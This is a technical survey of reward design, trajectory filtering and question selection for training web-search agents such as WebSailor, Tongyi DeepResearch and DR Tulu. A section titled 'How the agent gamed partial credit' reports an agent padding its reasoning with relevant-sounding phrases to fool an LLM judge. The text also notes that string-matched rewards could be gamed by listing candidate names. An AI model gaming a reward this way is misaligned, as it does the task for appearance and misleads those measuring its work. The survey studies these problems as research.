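| One search, then the word "Yes" in answer tags only | 0.7 |
| Ten searches, then a thorough report in answer tags but without citations | 0.7 |
| Ten searches, then a thorough report with citations but no closing answer tag | 0.5 |

An empty answer with correct tags earns 1.0 for format, the same as a good report with correct tags. It has an advantage only over outputs with missing tags, and the rubric judge should give it a very low score for content. A separate citation term checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. The format term would be a serious problem only if the agent could earn so little from the rubric that tags became its main source of reward.

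Rubric scores also make the problem with division less likely. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, so the weighted total can take many values. Eight weak reports will rarely all get the same total, whereas eight wrong short answers always get the same correctness score. The standard deviation therefore usually reflects differences in content as well as tags, which limits how far division can magnify a difference in tags.

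Shao and colleagues describe the format term as an easily computed signal that steers the model towards well-formed outputs even when no judgment of the content is available. They attribute DR Tulu's gains to the rubric reward and not to the auxiliary terms, but the experiment they cite removed only the citation term, so it doesn't show whether the format term helped.

### Before and after a cold start

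Rewarding correct answers only when they are well formatted works badly if the model rarely produces the required format. Suppose 10% of attempts are well formatted, 10% reach the right answer, and the two are independent. Only 1% of attempts then earn a reward, and a group of eight contains at least one of them about 8% of the time. With a separate bonus for correct formatting, at least one attempt earns the bonus in about 57% of groups, so the model has far more opportunities to learn the format.

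The case for a format bonus is strongest early in training, when a base model has had no cold start. R1-Searcher teaches the format in a separate first stage, where the reward doesn't depend on whether answers are correct. Unlike a permanent bonus, a separate stage lets designers stop rewarding wrong answers in the right format once the model has learned the tags.

After a cold start with supervised fine-tuning, a format gate or no format term is easier to justify than a format bonus. Xia and colleagues chose a gate because fine-tuning had already taught the model to follow the required format, and the Tongyi team dropped its format term for the same reason. Xia and colleagues leave more complex rewards to future work, so their benchmark results don't show that a gate is better than a bonus.

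A cold start teaches more than tags, however. Yang and colleagues trained two agents with reinforcement learning, one of which was first fine-tuned on 412 example trajectories. The two eventually earned similar training rewards, but the fine-tuned agent kept a lead of about 10 percentage points on Online-Mind2Web. On the hardest tasks, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points for the fine-tuned agent and 2.3 for the other. A format reward can replace the part of the cold start that teaches syntax, but it probably can't teach the agent how to work through a difficult task.

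A format term can still be useful later in training, to help keep the model from losing the format. If all eight attempts earn the bonus, it cancels out. If all eight answers are wrong and one attempt also breaks the format, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The term then acts mainly as a penalty for rare format mistakes. DR Tulu's cold-start examples had already passed a format filter, so its format term makes most sense as this kind of protection.

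Designers can also handle some format errors in software instead of through the reward. During testing, Wan and colleagues automatically repaired malformed tool calls where possible and otherwise sent the agent an error message so that it could try again. This added 1.2 points to the agent's score. Doing the same during training brought no meaningful improvement.

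## How did the reward change across Alibaba's Tongyi web agents?

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published a series of web agents in 2025. The early ones earned a small part of their reward for correct formatting, while Tongyi DeepResearch earned a reward only for correct answers. In October 2025, two more papers from the lab introduced partial credit for attempts that found only some of the right facts.

### A tenth of the reward for formatting

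The series began in May 2025 with WebDancer, whose reward was mostly for correctness and partly for format. *WebDancer* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, as did the later agents.

In July, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, used this reward:

- reward = 0.1 × format score + 0.9 × answer score

A fixed rule checks the format, including the tags and the order of reasoning, tool calls and results. An unnamed LLM judge checks the answer. A correctly formatted response earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong.

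WebSailor uses this reward to avoid reward hacking but doesn't explain which hack it prevents. The format rule is hard to game, but it can't stop an agent from exploiting mistakes by the judge, whose verdict determines 90% of the reward.

WebSailor's algorithm, DUPO, is a variant of GRPO that divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of wrong answers, this division could make the 0.1 formatting reward count as much as a correct answer. DUPO avoids this by replacing groups whose answers are all right or all wrong with copies of other groups. According to the formula, this filter depends only on correctness, so a group of wrong answers is dropped even if their formatting differs. The formatting reward has little effect in the remaining groups because each contains at least one correct answer.

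For another agent, WebShaper, the lab described search questions using set theory. The Tongyi team later used this method to make its training questions harder in a controlled way.

### Only the answer counts

In September, *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. It also stopped filtering out uninformative groups during training and used larger batches and groups instead. Its description of the algorithm doesn't define the reward, so it is unclear whether it kept the format score.

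Tongyi DeepResearch followed within weeks, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It has no format bonus because the cold start had already taught the model the format. The report names the judges for its benchmarks, such as GPT-4o for BrowseComp, but describes the check during training only as a match with the reference answer.

Both teams subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, with a leave-one-out adjustment that compares each attempt only with the others. If a group has G attempts, R is one attempt's reward and μ is the mean of all G rewards, the advantage is:

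- A = R − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1) = G / (G − 1) × (R − μ)

Both teams adopted leave-one-out to reduce the variance of the advantage. But if every group is the same size, leave-one-out only multiplies all advantages by the same constant. This is similar to slightly raising the learning rate, so it probably contributed little to stability.

Scores rose steeply over these months, but the reward was only one of many things that changed:

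| | WebSailor | WebSailor-V2 | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with added mid-training |
| Context limit (tokens) | 32,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Reward | 0.1 format, 0.9 answer | Not defined | 1 or 0 for the answer |
| Advantage divided by standard deviation | Yes | No | No |
| BrowseComp accuracy | 12.0% | 35.3% | 43.4% |

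WebSailor-V2 already scored 24.4% after supervised fine-tuning, twice the final WebSailor's score. Much of the improvement therefore came from better data, a newer model and a longer context.

### Leaving unfinished attempts out of the update

Giving every failure a reward of 0 caused problems in long training runs. Learning from all failures could lead to what the Tongyi team calls policy collapse, where the model stops behaving sensibly. WebSailor-V2 reports the same instability and describes one form of it as "format collapse". The cold start may teach the format well enough to make a format bonus unnecessary, but the model can evidently lose the format during reinforcement learning.

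Neither team shows a collapsed run. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 paper on adjusting advantages for search agents, includes an example of nonsensical output in which the agent's reasoning repeats a phrase, then turns into a string of unrelated words.

One likely cause is the length of the failures. The Tongyi algorithm averages the update over all the tokens in a group, so an attempt three times as long has three times the weight. Suppose two attempts are correct and three are wrong, each with 10,000 tokens written by the model, while three more reach the limit after 30,000 tokens without answering. The table multiplies the tokens by the advantage, without the leave-one-out factor:

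| Attempts | Total tokens | Advantage | Tokens × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 20,000 | +0.75 | +15,000 |
| Three wrong | 30,000 | −0.25 | −7,500 |
| Three unfinished | 90,000 | −0.25 | −22,500 |

The unfinished attempts account for three quarters of the total negative training signal. Most of their tokens may belong to sensible, well-formed tool calls, and a negative advantage makes these calls less likely without showing the model what to write instead. With enough repetition, the model could plausibly get worse at following the tool-call format.

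Both teams therefore exclude some failures, such as these unfinished attempts, from the training loss. They don't list the other failures they exclude, so nobody can fully reproduce this part of the recipe.

It also matters whether an excluded attempt still counts towards the group's average. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, also at Tongyi Lab, count it as a 0 in the average but leave it out of the loss. With the same eight attempts as above, the options give these advantages:

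| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full part of the update | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Counted in the average only | +0.75 | −0.25 | No update |
| Ignored completely | +0.60 | −0.40 | No update |

Counting unfinished attempts in the average makes the question look harder, so training reinforces a success more and discourages a wrong answer less than if those attempts were ignored completely.

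### What the exclusion stops teaching

Once the update ignores unfinished attempts, it no longer directly discourages the behavior that used up the available length, such as repeating searches or never committing to an answer. These agents often fail by running out of context. WebSailor reports that many of its agent's errors came from exceeding the context limit, and Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that forgot it was looking for a year, chased minor details and ran out of context.

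The exclusion also penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer, because an agent that gives a doubtful answer risks a negative advantage, while one that searches until it reaches the limit does not. Xu and colleagues did the opposite with F1+, which subtracts 0.1 when the agent never answers. But the two fixes address different failures, since their agents had learned to skip the answer, while the Tongyi agents reached the limit before answering.

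The model can still learn from its successes to finish within the token limit, since every successful attempt does so. The Tongyi team trained versions with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens on questions that were moderately difficult for the 64,000-token version. During training, responses became longer with the 64,000-token limit, stayed about the same length with the 48,000-token limit, and became shorter with the 32,000-token limit.

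The team attributes the shortening to the zero reward for solutions that don't fit. But if these runs used the exclusion, those zeros could not have directly discouraged long attempts. The agent must instead have learned to stop earlier from its successful attempts, which had to be short enough to fit. It would therefore learn nothing about stopping earlier from a question where every attempt fails or runs out of room.

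### Partial credit for a wrong answer

A reward of 1 or 0 also treats a near miss like a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director gets 0, the same as an agent that never identifies the actor.

The lab already has the information to tell these attempts apart. Its software builds questions from linked entities, such as people, films and places, but training usually discards all of them except the answer. Zhao and colleagues keep the entities and check how many appear in the agent's reasoning. They call the method entity-aware GRPO, or E-GRPO. If m is the share of a question's entities that an attempt mentions and M is the highest share in its group, the rewards are:

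- correct answer: 1
- wrong answer: 0.3 × m / M
- format error, or an attempt over the length or tool-call limit: 0

Suppose one attempt finds both entities and answers correctly, a second finds one and answers wrongly, and a third finds neither and also answers wrongly. Their rewards are 1, 0.15 and 0. After division by the standard deviation, which E-GRPO keeps, the advantages are +1.40, −0.53 and −0.87. If the reward were simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they would be +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. E-GRPO still discourages the second attempt, but less than the third.

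The effect is much stronger when every answer is wrong. If only one of eight attempts mentions any entity, it gets 0.3 even if it mentions just one of ten, because the formula compares it with the best attempt in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer. Format bonuses are magnified in the same way, but here the magnification at least favors an attempt that may have made progress.

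In a group with no correct answer, the size of the partial-credit weight makes no difference because the division cancels it. Partial credit therefore keeps its full effect in these groups until the weight reaches 0, which may be why Zhao and colleagues saw no clear benefit from gradually lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 training steps. The weight does matter when some answers are correct. Of the values they tested, 0.3 worked best, and raising the weight to 0.5 lowered accuracy on most benchmarks.

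### How the agent gamed partial credit

In early experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent's reasoning mentioned the right entities. The agent learned to earn credit by padding its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that didn't include the correct entities. They switched to exact string matching, which also takes much less compute. They later tried matching against 5 to 10 variants of each name, generated by a language model before training, which raised scores slightly on three of four benchmarks.

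A name counts toward the reward only if it appears in the agent's reasoning, not just in the text its tools return. Otherwise an agent would earn credit for opening a page that contains the right name, even if it overlooked the name.

String matching still can't distinguish a finding from a guess. In one trajectory that Zhao and colleagues publish, the agent writes that it needs to confirm whether an explorer received "the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal". The medal is on the entity list, so the phrase counts as a match before the agent confirms anything. The reward also has no deduction for wrong names, so an agent could list many candidates in its reasoning without penalty unless it reached the length limit. Zhao and colleagues don't report this behavior, but it resembles the padding that Wu and colleagues saw when they rewarded recall.

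### What partial credit added

Zhao and colleagues trained models with and without partial credit on the same 1,000 questions. This is the most controlled test of a reward in the Tongyi series. The table shows average accuracy on GAIA, xbench-DeepSearch and the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp:

| Model size | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning, reward 1 or 0 | After reinforcement learning, partial credit |
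|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| 30 billion parameters | 30.8% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

Partial credit nearly doubled the gain from reinforcement learning for the smaller model and increased it by about half for the larger one. The extra gain for the larger model is less certain, because it is 0.9 points and two of the four benchmarks have only about 100 questions each. Still, partial credit gave higher scores on all four benchmarks at both sizes.

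The agent with partial credit also made fewer tool calls than the one without it, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as greater efficiency. *EG-GRPO* (2026) describes a similarly named method that rewards individual steps for finding evidence. It reports the reverse, with tool calls falling sharply under ordinary GRPO and more gradually with the extra reward. Both partial-credit methods helped agents find more of the relevant facts, so the number of calls alone is a poor measure of whether partial credit works.

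### Partial credit for long lists

Some questions ask for a whole list, such as all the authors who have won two particular prizes. *WebLeaper* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds questions that can require dozens of entities. An all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive for these. An agent with an independent 90% chance of finding each of 30 entities would find all 30 only about 4% of the time.

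They use a score based on precision and recall instead. For each entity in the answer key, the software finds the most similar entity that the agent retrieved and gives the pair a score from 0 to 1. The average of these scores is the recall. Precision works the other way round and averages the best match for each entity that the agent retrieved. The reward combines precision P and recall C:

- reward = (1 + ω²) × P × C / (ω² × P + C)

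Precision and recall count equally when the constant ω is 1, and higher values favor recall. Suppose the key has 20 entities and the agent retrieves 25, of which 15 are exactly right and the others match nothing. Recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.60, so the reward is 0.67 with ω = 1 and 0.71 with ω = 2, while an all-or-nothing reward would be 0.

The precision term penalizes irrelevant entities, which E-GRPO does not. Tao and colleagues also vary the comparison by entity type. Names might need a nearly exact match, while a language model might compare more abstract concepts. They rejected using a single judge for the whole list because its scores would be inconsistent, and using a judge for every entity because it would cost too much.

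This reward applies to about 500 questions. The rest of the training data keeps its original rewards, which are often 1 or 0. The algorithm is GRPO with division by the standard deviation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 37.8% to 38.8% on BrowseComp and from 69.9% to 73.2% on GAIA. On WideSearch, a benchmark of questions with long lists as answers, the share of completely correct lists rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, and a score for correct rows rose from 23.0 to 31.0.

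Such low rates of complete success support the argument against an all-or-nothing reward. But Tao and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent with that kind of reward, so the gains could come from the new questions or from reinforcement learning in general.

### Do data and environment matter more than the algorithm?

WebSailor-V2 shares the Tongyi team's view that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. It reports reaching this view after trying many algorithms, but doesn't publish the comparisons.

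Its most specific evidence is a run trained on BrowseComp's test questions, which gave substantially worse results than training on synthetic questions. The team suspects that the human-written questions are too few and too inconsistent to learn from. They may also have been too hard. The fine-tuned model answered only 24.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly, so on many questions every attempt may have failed, leaving no successful attempt for a reward of 1 or 0 to reinforce.

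The experiments in the Tongyi report don't test the claim directly either. They vary the context limit and show that rewards rise similarly in a simulated environment and on the live web. None compares algorithms on the same data, or compares stable and unstable environments using the same algorithm.

Tao and colleagues provide better evidence that data matters. Training on 5,000 examples from WebSailor-V2 gave an average of 44.1% on five benchmarks. Adding another 5,000 of the same kind raised this to 45.2%. Adding their simplest questions instead lowered it to 36.4%, and adding their most complex ones raised it to 48.4%. This 12-point range is far larger than the 0.9 to 2.2 points Zhao and colleagues gained from partial credit. However, Tao and colleagues compared data for supervised fine-tuning, and the lab's claim is about reinforcement learning.

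Results from another agent suggest that the training algorithm can matter as much as the reward. Pang and colleagues' agent got worse with a standard variant of GRPO and improved only after they changed how training handles long attempts.

The claim also depends on what counts as data. WebSailor-V2 treats the handling of failed attempts as part of selecting training samples and describes it as one of the most important factors in stable learning. But excluding a failure from the loss doesn't change the questions or the environment. If filtering failures counts as part of the algorithm, then the lab's own reports of collapse are evidence that the algorithm matters a great deal.

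## How are example trajectories selected before reinforcement learning?

Rejection sampling, the usual way to prepare a cold start, leaves out every attempt that fails a set of checks. The agent learns to imitate the attempts that pass, so the checks act as a reward. By comparison, the Tongyi team leaves some failed attempts out of the reinforcement-learning update.

### Why a filter acts as a reward

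For one question, let π(y) be the probability that the model produces trajectory y, and let r(y) be 1 if the trajectory passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The expected reward J is then the model's pass rate:

- J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, change the model's weights in the direction that raises J. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), that direction is:

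- ∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

This is an average over trajectories sampled from the model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling N trajectories, multiplying each ∇log π(y) by its reward and dividing the total by N. Rejected trajectories contribute nothing, and the passing ones all have the same weight. Supervised fine-tuning on the passing trajectories computes the same sum, because it raises their log-probability. It divides by the number of passing trajectories instead of N, which only changes the size of the step.

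If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Subtracting the mean makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction over many groups.

The equivalence is exact only for the first step on the model's own outputs. After that step, the trajectories no longer come from the current model, yet developers often reuse them. DR Tulu, for example, goes through its cold-start examples five times. When another model wrote the trajectories, even the first update is not a policy-gradient step for the student. The student learns to imitate the teacher's passing trajectories, including behavior it would rarely have tried.

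The number of trajectories kept per question also affects how much weight each question gets. If a model passes an easy question in all eight attempts and a hard one in only one of eight, keeping every pass gives the easy question eight times the weight. Keeping one pass per question weights them equally, which amounts to increasing the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself.

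### Common filters and their biases

Most filters combine several checks and keep only trajectories that pass all of them. The combined reward is a product of ones and zeros, like the format gate in InfoSeek. Each check also removes some useful trajectories.

| Check | What it keeps | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Valid tags and tool calls | Few examples of recovering from a malformed call |
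| Correct answer | Answers that match the key | Easier questions, lucky guesses and mistakes in the key |
| Maximum length | Trajectories that fit the student's context | Fewer of the long searches that hard questions need |
| Minimum number of tool calls | Longer searches | Fewer quick solutions, so the student may search when it doesn't need to |
| Repetition | Trajectories without repeated queries or text | Fewer cases of sensibly returning to a page to check a detail |
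| Judged quality | Trajectories that an LLM judge scores highly | Whatever the judge overrates |

For WebSailor, Li and colleagues kept trajectories with a correct answer, at most 32,000 tokens and more than five tool calls. This left just over 2,000 examples.

Keeping only correct trajectories favors easy questions, and requiring a minimum number of tool calls partly offsets this. Suppose half the questions are easy and a teacher solves 90% of them, but only 10% of the hard ones. With one attempt per question, nine in ten correct trajectories come from easy questions. Requiring more than five tool calls removes many of these. The same requirement would remove more than half of WebDancer's training set, because those trajectories have only two tool calls each.

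Li and colleagues found that WebSailor sometimes makes several tool calls on seemingly simple questions, although in many such cases it was checking its first finding against other sources. Filtering for trajectories with a minimum number of tool calls may have caused this, but they didn't train a version without the minimum. The extra calls don't seem to have hurt accuracy, since WebSailor beat the other methods they tested on 200 simple factual questions.

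They are more critical of the length limit, which they chose because the student handles long contexts less well than the teachers do. They acknowledge that it may reduce the agent's ability to solve more complex problems.

### Lucky guesses and wrong keys

A correct-answer filter, like a correctness reward, can't distinguish research from guessing. Suppose a teacher makes eight attempts at a question with four plausible candidates. Two attempts check the evidence and find the true answer. The other six search briefly and pick a candidate at random, so each has a one-in-four chance of matching the answer key. The table shows what the filter keeps on average if the key is right and if it wrongly lists another candidate.

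| Answer key | Careful attempts kept | Guesses kept | Guesses as a share of kept attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 100% |

When the answer key is correct, the filtered examples contain a smaller share of guesses than the teacher's attempts, 75% of which were guesses. Training on these examples therefore makes a student guess less often if it is the same model as the teacher, but more often if it would otherwise have guessed only 20% of the time. When the answer key is wrong, the filter rejects both careful attempts and keeps only guesses that happened to match the wrong answer.

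Synthetic questions can realistically have wrong answer keys. Li and colleagues publish an example that asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital, and the printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. The mistake may be in the paper rather than in the training data. A key this implausible would do little harm, because hardly any trajectory would match it and the question would drop out. A plausible wrong key is worse because some trajectories will match it.

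An answer key can also omit valid answers. WebSailor reports that, on manual inspection, some of its questions may have several valid answers, although the listed one always satisfies the conditions. The filter rejects a trajectory that reaches an unlisted valid answer, even if it establishes that answer carefully.

### How DR Tulu selected its examples

GPT-5 generated most of DR Tulu's roughly 16,000 cold-start trajectories, using the agent's search tools and writing out its reasoning as instructed. Shao and colleagues discarded trajectories that had malformed tool calls or citations, or that didn't produce a tagged answer within 15 tool calls.

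For questions with a short answer, the filter also required either an F1 above 0.9 or an LLM judge's verdict that the answer and the key mean the same. The F1 threshold is much stricter than using F1 as a reward, because one missing or extra word drops the score below 0.9 when the key has four words or fewer. A date with the wrong year can therefore pass only if the judge makes a mistake. The judge can also accept correct answers that are worded differently from the key, but any wrong answer it accepts meets this requirement too.

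About 5,800 of the trajectories are for short-answer questions, and the other 10,250 (64%) are for reports. Shao and colleagues selected the report questions with a model that scored how much searching and synthesis each one needed. They also used rubrics to grade the trajectories, but don't say whether they discarded low-scoring ones.

One thousand of the report trajectories came from Ai2 ScholarQA, an existing system that collects all its search results before it starts writing. To turn its records into examples of step-by-step searching, Shao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each finished section and the papers it cites, and had it write a query that could have led to those papers. They placed these queries, the papers and the system's planning notes in sequence before the final report. Because GPT-4.1 saw the results before writing the queries, the examples probably contain few failed searches,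 so a model trained on them has little chance to learn what to do when a search fails.

DR Tulu's examples average about 3.6 tool calls across the whole set, and most would fall below WebSailor's minimum. The difference suits the two agents' tasks, since DR Tulu can make at most ten tool calls per question, while WebSailor can make up to 30 and is trained to find obscure facts.

### Filtering the agent's own trajectories

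Shao and colleagues also tried a stricter filter. After the cold start, they had the fine-tuned agent attempt each question in a random sample of the cold-start questions two to four times. They reapplied the earlier checks. For reports, they also used a judge to score rubric coverage (how well the report meets its criteria) and citation precision (whether its citations are relevant), and kept only trajectories that scored above 0.6 on both. They then fine-tuned the agent further on the remaining trajectories.

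Here the model is trained on trajectories it generated itself, so this stage is close to a round of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. The thresholds discard much of the information in the scores. A report that scores 0.61 on both measures counts as much as one that scores 0.95 on both, while a report that scores 0.98 for coverage and 0.58 for citations is excluded.

The extra stage slightly improved the fine-tuned agent but made it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and on a benchmark of scientific literature reports, the agent later fell behind one trained from the original cold start. Shao and colleagues therefore returned to the original cold start for the final DR Tulu.

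The paper doesn't identify the cause. The extra training may have made the agent's attempts more alike, leaving GRPO fewer differences within each group to learn from. It is also possible that the extra fine-tuning did the damage and the filter made no difference. Separating these explanations would have required another agent fine-tuned on its own unfiltered trajectories.

### Alibaba's filters and distillation-only projects

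Alibaba's later papers give less detail about their filters than WebSailor does. Li and colleagues state only that they used open-source models to generate the trajectories for WebSailor-V2 and then applied rejection sampling. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a "rigorous rejection sampling protocol" that keeps high-quality trajectories that solve problems in diverse ways, but gives no criteria for quality or diversity.

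The report is slightly more specific about mid-training, the stage before the cold start. The team filtered synthetic plans using the facts it had built each question from, and filtered reasoning chains by length and by whether their answers were consistent. It also relaxed the length limit for the cold start, where the training data includes trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens, four times WebSailor's maximum.

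WebSailor filtered its trajectories and also replaced their reasoning. Li and colleagues found the teachers' reasoning too long and too distinctive in style, so they kept only the actions and tool results and had another model write a short justification for each action. That model was given the result of the action as well as the history before it, so its reasoning could benefit from hindsight and might include a convincing explanation for a lucky search that the teacher never had.

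Distillation-only projects train the student only to imitate a teacher, so no later reward can correct for bad trajectories that pass the filter. In *OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on 11,700 examples. They filtered the questions carefully but describe the training as "without any heuristic data filtering", which leaves open whether they discarded trajectories with wrong answers.

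Their main method is to help the teacher produce better trajectories. The teacher sees the latest tool result in full, but only summaries of earlier ones, so irrelevant text doesn't distract it. The student learns to make the same decisions with all the original results in its context. Unlike a filter, this method changes which trajectories the teacher writes, so it could be especially useful for hard questions, where a filter alone might have very few successes to choose from.

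| Project | Teacher | Answer check | Other checks on trajectories | Examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | Open reasoning models | Yes | At most 32,000 tokens, more than five tool calls | Just over 2,000 | Yes |
| WebSailor-V2 | Open models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Open models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
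| DR Tulu | GPT-5, Ai2 ScholarQA | Short answers only | Format, answer within 15 tool calls, rubric assessment with no stated cutoff | About 16,000 | Yes |
| OpenSeeker | Not named | Not specified | No heuristic filtering | 11,700 | No |

### Do stricter filters help?

None of these projects reports the experiment that would answer this question, which is to train the same model on strictly and loosely filtered trajectories from the same pool, then continue both versions through reinforcement learning.

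OpenSeeker, which reports no heuristic filtering, scored higher after supervised fine-tuning than WebSailor-V2, which used rejection sampling and started from the same model. The scores were 48.4% and 28.3% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, and 29.5% and 24.4% on the English version. OpenSeeker's English score comes from only 200 questions, too few to be confident about a five-point difference. The two projects also used different questions and context limits, so these results are not evidence that filtering is unnecessary.

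Du and colleagues also compare OpenSeeker with MiroThinker, an open agent that scored 10.6% on BrowseComp after fine-tuning on 147,000 examples. They conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. This is plausible, but MiroThinker started from a different model, and the comparison doesn't show which filter, if any, would have improved its data.

Its successor, *OpenSeeker-v2*, attributes its improvement to harder questions and richer trajectories, which average 64.67 steps, up from 46.97 in the first version. This is consistent with the reasoning behind WebSailor's minimum number of tool calls. But harder questions can also lengthen trajectories, so the result doesn't show how much stricter filtering contributed.

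There is better evidence that a cold start helps. When Li and colleagues skipped it, WebSailor improved more during reinforcement learning but ended at a much lower accuracy, especially on BrowseComp. Shao and colleagues found that even 5% of their examples, or about 800 trajectories, gave reinforcement learning a better start than none. The full set worked better than 5%, so filtering out too many examples could hurt. Scores on report benchmarks after fine-tuning mostly stopped improving once they had used half the data, so they had some room to filter report examples more strictly.

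DR Tulu's results also show that the fine-tuned agent's scores and the reward it later earns in training are both unreliable for choosing a filter. The version without a cold start earned more reward than the version with one but did much worse on the benchmarks.

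## Which questions are kept for reinforcement learning?

Before reinforcement learning, the agent imitates example trajectories that designers have filtered. During reinforcement learning, it generates its own trajectories, and designers choose which questions it practices on. They mostly want questions that the agent answers correctly only some of the time.

### The chance of a mixed group

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. When the reward is either 1 or 0, the model therefore learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

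Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent. All G attempts in a group then succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other group is mixed:

- chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 5 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 57% | 81% |
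| 0.25 | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 57% | 81% |

An agent that solves a question 1% of the time needs an average of about 13 groups of eight attempts, or just over 100 attempts, to produce one mixed group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers. A question the agent solves 90% of the time is as likely to produce a mixed group as one it solves 10% of the time.

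The problem grows as the agent improves. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduced a variant of GRPO, reports that the number of questions the model answered correctly in every attempt kept rising during training. As a result, fewer questions contributed to each update and the updates became noisier.

### Filtering once before training

The simplest method is to have the model attempt every question several times before reinforcement learning and remove those it always solves or always fails. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes building the first training set this way, with the cold-start model making the attempts. For WebSailor, Li and colleagues removed only the questions that the model solved in all eight attempts. They kept those it always failed, since it may become able to solve them later.

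Removing questions that the agent fails on every attempt is risky because a few attempts give a poor estimate of difficulty. An agent with a 5% success rate on a question fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, so the filter would discard about two thirds of such questions. The estimate also goes out of date during training. If the success rate on a question rises from 50% to 95%, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures falls from 99% to 34%.

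Designers can repeat the filter between training stages. In *Fathom-DeepResearch*, Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on 4,988 questions. They then assembled a second set and filtered it against the trained agent, which left 5,077 questions for the next stage.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO filters during training instead. Its method, dynamic sampling, works as follows:

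1. Draw a batch of questions and generate G attempts at each.
2. Score the attempts and discard every group that is entirely right or entirely wrong.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer.
4. If the buffer has too few groups for an update, draw more questions and repeat.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

The best evidence for dynamic sampling comes from mathematics. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, *DAPO* reports 30% accuracy for plain GRPO, 42% after several other changes and 50% after adding dynamic sampling. This eight-point gain was the largest from any one change, but it may partly depend on the earlier changes because dynamic sampling was added last.

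*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), by contrast, reports that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about 75 steps. Its explanation is that the method can remove all the correct responses to a question and leave the wrong ones. But DAPO keeps or discards all the responses to a question together, so this experiment may have tested a different method.

The main drawback is the extra sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a recipe for a mathematics model, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. *DAPO* reports that total training time barely changes, because the longest responses largely determine how long each batch takes and the model needs fewer updates. Search agents may not benefit in the same way, since each extra round of attempts must also wait for search engines and web pages.

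WebSailor avoids this delay by copying mixed groups instead. If 40 of 64 groups are mixed, DAPO draws new questions until it has 24 more mixed groups, while WebSailor fills the 24 places with random copies from the 40. The copies add no new information. On average, the update is the same as averaging over the 40 mixed groups, but the random copying gives some groups more weight than others.

Li and colleagues report that copying is about two to three times as fast as DAPO's method, but they don't compare the accuracy of the resulting agents. Even with the speedup, training was so slow that they stopped WebSailor's reinforcement learning after 50 steps.

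Fathom-DeepResearch multiplies the advantages in mixed groups by the total number of groups divided by the number of mixed ones, instead of using new attempts or copies. In the same example, the multiplier is 64 / 40 = 1.6. This keeps the update from shrinking when few groups are mixed, without the random weights that copying introduces.

WebSailor-V2 relies on larger batches and groups instead. At a 5% success rate, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 raises the chance of a mixed group from 34% to 56%. Larger groups don't produce more mixed groups from the same number of attempts, though, because two groups of 8 would produce 0.67 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.56 for one group of 16. Their advantage is a more reliable group average, which was one of the reasons Li and colleagues gave for the change.

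### Refreshing the questions

The Tongyi team regularly replaces questions that have become too easy. After the initial filter, the process has three parts:

- During training, the software checks the latest attempts to find questions that the agent has mastered.
- In parallel, a separate process has intermediate versions of the agent attempt questions from the entire original pool. It collects those that have become moderately difficult.
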